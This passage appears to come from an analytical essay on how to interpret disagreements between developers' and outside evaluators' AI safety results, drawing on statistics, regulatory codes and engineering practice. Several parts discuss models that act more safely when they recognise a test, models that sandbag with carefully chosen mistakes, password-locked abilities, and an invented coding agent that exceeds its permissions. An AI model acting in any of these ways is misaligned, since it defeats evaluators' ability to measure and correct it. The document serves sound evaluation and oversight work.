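Agreement between two tests doesn't show that their answer is correct. In Sarkar's study, the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent across repeated runs than the smaller one, but it found only 84% of the marked parts of the prompts, while the smaller one found 94%.

Two teams that use the same test can also share its flaws. In the photographs that Barrios and Barrios examined, the dangerous scenes were usually larger files because the benchmark's creators had taken them from a different source. A model that relied on size would have scored well every time a team used the benchmark. To check for this, they padded all the images to the same dimensions. The two models that had ranked the scenes best did almost as well as before, so they had not relied on size.

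The most troublesome shared error would come from a model that can tell when it is being tested. Test prompts may be unusually tidy, involve invented companies or offer too convenient a chance to misbehave. If a model behaves more safely whenever it recognises these signs, every test that contains them will understate the risk.

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and always behaves safely on those. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour will be about 2%. If two teams each run 1,000 prompts, both will find around 20 unsafe answers, and the 95% interval for their pooled result will be about 1.4% to 2.6%. The true rate is several times higher than the top of that interval. The formulas above would not detect this error, because it affects both results equally and cancels out of the difference between them.

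Both tests could also overstate the risk. A model might carry out a harmful request because it has recognised the situation as a simulation in which no one can get hurt.

Volkswagen's software caused the same problem in emission tests, and regulators made progress by changing the test conditions. An evaluator can try this with a model. If a second team makes its prompts look more like ordinary use, so that the model recognises only half of them as tests, the measured rate in the example rises from 2% to 5%. With 1,000 prompts in each test, that difference is 3.7 standard errors. An exact copy of the first test would have agreed with it and left the error undetected.

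## Whether the engineering rules apply to AI safety evaluations

Nuclear, drug and vehicle regulators have written rules for interpreting a difference between a developer's safety result and an outside evaluator's, but AI evaluators have very few.

### What developers must do when results differ

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on a Future of Life Institute website. A developer that signs must normally have independent evaluators test its model before release. It must attach any available reports from these evaluators to the report it sends the EU's AI Office, and explain whether and how their input informed the decision to proceed.

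The AI Office will therefore probably see both results if they differ, but the Code sets neither an agreement band nor a default rule. Its closest provision is for comparing two models. A developer may skip outside evaluation if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than a safe reference model "within a negligible margin of error", a margin the Code does not quantify.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten government members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's and to investigate "substantial discrepancies". It doesn't specify how large a discrepancy must be to count as substantial, and it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

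The check is meant to catch a badly set-up model, but its exploratory set might contain only two to five questions. If the developer reports a score of 80%, a sound copy of the model will get three or fewer of five questions right 26% of the time, while a damaged copy that can answer only half the questions will get at least four right 19% of the time. The check also treats the developer's score as the reference, so an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match loses much of the independence that a confirmatory test needs.

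NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, intends the practices to be voluntary for developers and evaluators, so the guidance cannot oblige a developer to act on an outside test result.

### Two disagreements over scores

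In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the set, measured about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (OpenAI used 180 from an older edition, while Epoch AI used 290). ARC Prize said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December.

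The two scores, based on 180 and 290 problems, are about four standard errors apart, so chance is a poor explanation. The other explanations are all plausible, but outsiders could not fully distinguish between them because OpenAI never released the December model. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but the same disagreement over a test of dangerous abilities would have left a regulator with no way to choose between the two scores.

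Scores can differ this much even when one team runs everything. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compares one small model's scores from three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. With 300 questions per benchmark, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points between two packages. The packages were scoring different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compared the model's probabilities for the full answers, and another compared its probabilities for the letters A to D.

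### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Sometimes the test itself is faulty, and an accurate replication reproduces the fault. SWE-bench Pro gives a model 731 programming tasks and uses hidden tests to check its code. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it validated its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for its model GPT-5.4.

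In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the whole set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Some hidden tests rejected working code, and others accepted incomplete code.

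OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, close to the average of the two counts, and retracted its recommendation. It attributes the difference between the counts to cautious labelling by the agents. Confirming that would require a task-by-task comparison, but the result would not change the decision, since even the lower count, 27%, is far too high. Both counts may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

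The best pass rate on the set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. No single correction factor can fix the scores, because overly strict tests lower them and overly lenient tests raise them. CAIS's replication was good evidence that its harness worked like OpenAI's, but it could not have shown that the tasks were sound.

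### Agreement bands and demonstrated causes

A band based on ordinary scatter needs data that evaluators mostly don't have. To collect it, several teams would have to run the same evaluation on the same frozen model, as laboratories do for ISO 5725, and do so again for each type of evaluation. NIST has published statistical methods that help estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, but one team's data cannot show how much results vary between teams. Until evaluators have data from several teams, the developer and the outside evaluator can base the band on how large a difference would change the release decision.

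Fixing the tolerance band beforehand is much easier. Before comparing their two processors, Barrios and Barrios predicted that at least 95% of the scores would agree within their tolerance. When far fewer did, they reported that the prediction had failed and did not widen the tolerance. They later added outcomes for two early analyses to the prediction file without changing the existing entries.

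The rule that evaluators must demonstrate what caused a result before discarding it should apply well to AI safety evaluations. A drug laboratory often cannot recreate a bad dilution, but AI evaluators can change one thing at a time by giving the same answers to another grader or running the same model in another harness. They therefore have less excuse for relying on a cause that is only plausible.

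They do need the raw records. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had six AI agents handle consecutive steps of a simulated supply chain, planted a defect at one step, and asked another model to find it. In the cases where none of the agents' reports named the right step, this auditor found it only 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documentation. A random guess would have been right 20% of the time. (These figures are for one of the two models that Arslan used as agents. The pattern was similar for the other.)

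When Arslan deleted the line in which agents named a suspected step, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agent had named the wrong step, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where it had named the right one. An outside evaluator can get some of the benefit of both withholding and seeing the developer's explanation by recording a view based on the logs before reading it.

### Retests when evaluators need many attempts

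The FDA limits retests so that a company cannot repeat a test until it passes. AI evaluators, by contrast, need to test repeatedly, because a model's first score often understates what it can do. Elicitation means trying many prompts, tools and budgets, so a strict limit on attempts would produce falsely reassuring results.

But unlimited attempts can also inflate a score. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, whichever of 20 harnesses it uses. The best of the 20 scores will average about 53%, purely through luck.

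Evaluators can resolve the conflict by splitting the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of them for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until tuning is finished, then using those for the reported result. Tuning is then like developing a laboratory method, and the limit on retests needs to cover only the reserved tasks. However, the result is less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. If 25 of 100 tasks remain and the model completes about half of them, the difference between two teams' scores has a standard error of 14 points, so even a 25-point gap might be due to chance.

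The number of attempts is part of what a jailbreak test measures. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 100 independent attempts 63% of the time, so a team that reports 1% per attempt and a team that reports 63% over 100 attempts may agree. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found no single broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently across ten leading models. It recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance.

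### Keeping the model and the logs

An AI model is in some ways easier to retain than urine samples or tablets. An exact copy doesn't decay, testing doesn't use it up, and two laboratories with the same copy can rule out a badly split sample. For most leading models, however, only the developer can keep that copy.

The European Commission's Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, but it doesn't require them to keep the tested model or the complete logs. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. If a grader mislabelled 1% of the answers, five samples would include a mislabelled answer only about 5% of the time. The international network gives better advice on this point. It tells evaluators to keep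 full logs of the model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code and settings.

For retained samples to work, the developer would have to keep the tested version and its safeguards in working order until any dispute is over. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file at the time of the test, so that anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the one that was tested.

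A fingerprint doesn't help an evaluator who can reach the model only through the developer's servers, but a statistical check might. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a method from educational testing to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. The method estimates how difficult each question is and predicts which ones a particular model will get right, so an unexpected pattern suggests that a different model is answering. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that it can detect a change of model and naive sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. A model that chose its mistakes carefully might still escape detection.

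### Why a weaker replication does not refute a capability

One valid demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, even if later attempts fail. If a developer's team gets a model to complete a simulated attack on a company network and an outside team does not, the outside team may have had weaker tools or less time.

For the demonstration to be valid, the evaluator must rule out a leaked solution, an exploited flaw in the scoring program, a grader's mistake, and more human help than a real attacker would have. One success also doesn't show that the ability is reliable. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 0.1% to 11%. The teams still have to compare success rates when the acceptance limit concerns reliability.

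Whether to accept the confirmatory result therefore depends on which evaluator demonstrated the dangerous ability. If the developer found no such ability and the outside evaluator demonstrates one, the outside evaluator's result should replace the developer's. If the developer demonstrated the ability and the outside evaluator cannot, the developer's result should stand unless the outside evaluator shows, with more evidence than a low score, that the demonstration was invalid.

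A claim that a behaviour is rare can also fail because the test prompts leave out situations in which it occurs. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent prompts, sees no unsafe answers, and concludes with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. An outside evaluator then runs 1,000 prompts meant to represent the same kind of use and finds five unsafe answers. If the true rate were 0.1%, five or more would appear only about 0.4% of the time. Running another 3,000 prompts from the developer's collection without an unsafe answer would not restore the claim, because that collection most likely leaves out the situations that produced the five.

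The outside test must still measure the same thing as the primary measurement. If the evaluator searched for prompts that provoke unsafe answers and found five, that refutes a claim that the model never gives unsafe answers, but it doesn't show how often the model gives them in ordinary use.

Accepting the more worrying valid result by default suits both kinds of claim. It also fits the Code, which requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. But developers would then have the same reason as car manufacturers to avoid second tests, so the default would work only if someone else could require those tests.

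### Planted cases as an equivalent of the imposed leak

The reactor operator checks the sensors by adding a leak of known size. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is to plant a known fault and see whether the evaluation finds it.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a safety-scoring tool validated on pairs of models, each consisting of a standard model and a copy edited to remove its tendency to refuse. This is a sensible check, but the deliberate fault is very large. A tool that detects it may still miss a model that complies slightly too often.

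An evaluator could make the planted fault smaller by secretly sending only some of the prompts to the faulty model. If p is the unsafe rate measured earlier, q is the share of prompts sent to the faulty model, and f is the faulty model's known unsafe rate, then

expected rate = (1 − q)p + qf

If p is 1%, q is 5% and f is 80%, the evaluation should measure 4.95%. If its grader detects only half of unsafe answers, the evaluation will measure about 2.95%. A sample of 1,000 prompts would usually be large enough to reveal this shortfall.

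This check misses the same kind of error as the reactor's. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers adds almost the same amount to both measurements, so the check still passes. Evaluators can detect this error with clean twins, copies of the planted cases without the fault. Arslan used such twins, and also dropped one type of defect because both models had flagged every example in a trial run. A fault that every model catches cannot show which model is more sensitive. On the remaining types, three of seven cheaper models raised no alarm in 300 calls, the kind of insensitivity that planted cases should expose.

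Planted faults can also test elicitation. A developer can train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then give the model to evaluators without the password. If they cannot elicit the ability, their failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

All these checks cover only faults that someone thought to plant. A model edited to stop refusing doesn't hide the change, so detecting one is weak evidence that the checks would detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

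### Objections to borrowing the rules

AI evaluators have no reference standard, such as a model with a certified unsafe rate of 2%, but they can use planted cases to check their instruments. The engineers at Pilgrim checked theirs in much the same way, without knowing the true leakage of their containment.

Unsettled measurands are a more serious problem. Evaluators have not agreed on what counts as a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example. Vehicle regulators dealt with a similar problem by adopting a convention that defined emissions by a particular driving cycle. A convention for AI would have to specify the harness, the budget and the attacker's resources. The European Commission's Code partly does this by requiring evaluators to elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. A convention makes results comparable, but Volkswagen's cars met the emissions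 convention and still polluted, so agreement between tests under a convention cannot be the only evidence of safety.

Freezing a version establishes which model the teams tested, but developers also change models after testing, so customers may soon be using a different one. Under the Code, a developer must complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its safety case. The main weakness of this requirement is that the developer is the first to judge whether a change does so.

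Outside evaluators usually depend on developers for access, so an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason not to press an unfavorable result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that claims become less reproducible as their consequences grow. The Code offers some protection by requiring that evaluators be financially independent and get adequate time (for example, 20 business days) and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But only companies that chose to sign the Code have made these commitments, and each still picks its own evaluators before release. The EPA can select an engine and test it itself, and an AI regulator would need a similar power for the comparison with vehicle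 testing to hold.

### A hypothetical disagreement from start to finish

The following case is invented. A developer wants to release a coding agent, and the acceptance limit is that the agent may exceed its permissions in at most 1% of tasks. Before testing, the developer and an outside evaluator agree on these terms:

- Each will run 1,000 independent tasks on the same frozen version, with the same safeguards on.
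- A difference of more than 0.9 percentage points is a discrepancy. Two sound tests of an agent exactly at the limit would differ by more than that less than 5% of the time.
- They may run one retest, on 1,000 reserved tasks.
- If they find no cause, the highest valid result stands.

The developer finds violations in 3 tasks (0.3%) and the evaluator in 20 (2.0%). The difference is 1.7 points, so they have a discrepancy.

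They first confirm that the model fingerprints, safeguards and definitions of a violation match. Only the harnesses and graders differ. They then exchange logs, run both graders on all of them, and have people read every log that either grader flagged.

| Source of the logs | Flagged by developer's grader | Flagged by evaluator's grader | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1,000 tasks | 3 | 9 | 8 |
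| Evaluator's 1,000 tasks | 8 | 20 | 18 |

They also give both graders 50 logs with planted violations and the same 50 logs without them. The developer's grader catches 21 of the planted violations (42%) and the evaluator's catches 47. The developer's grader had also flagged 11 of the 26 confirmed violations, again 42%. They have therefore demonstrated that the developer's grader misses violations at a rate that explains the discrepancy, so they invalidate the developer's original count but keep it in the record.

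Neither grader flagged any of the 50 clean twins. With a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which would produce nearly 60 false violations in 1,000 clean logs. People therefore had to read the flagged logs, and they rejected three flags.

The corrected results are 0.8% and 1.8%. The 1.0-point difference is still outside the band, and only the developer's result meets the limit. The developer suggests that the evaluator's harness pushes the agent to hurry. This is plausible, so they use their one retest to run the reserved tasks in both harnesses. Human reviewers confirm 12 violations in the developer's harness and 15 in the evaluator's. This 0.3-point difference doesn't show that the evaluator's harness caused the disagreement.

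Chance may explain the remaining difference, since 8 and 18 violations are only about two standard errors apart. But the developer cannot discard the 18 for that reason, and the agreement does not allow another retest. Under the default, the 1.8% stands and the agent fails. It would also have failed if the results had been averaged, because the four corrected results together give 53 violations in 4,000 runs, or 1.3%.

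If the results had been swapped, with the developer measuring 1.8% and the evaluator 0.8%, the agent would still have failed, because the lower result would not have cancelled the higher one. The developer can change the agent and resubmit it, but the changed agent is a new item that needs its own tests on tasks the developer hasn't seen. The 1.8% remains the result for the old version.
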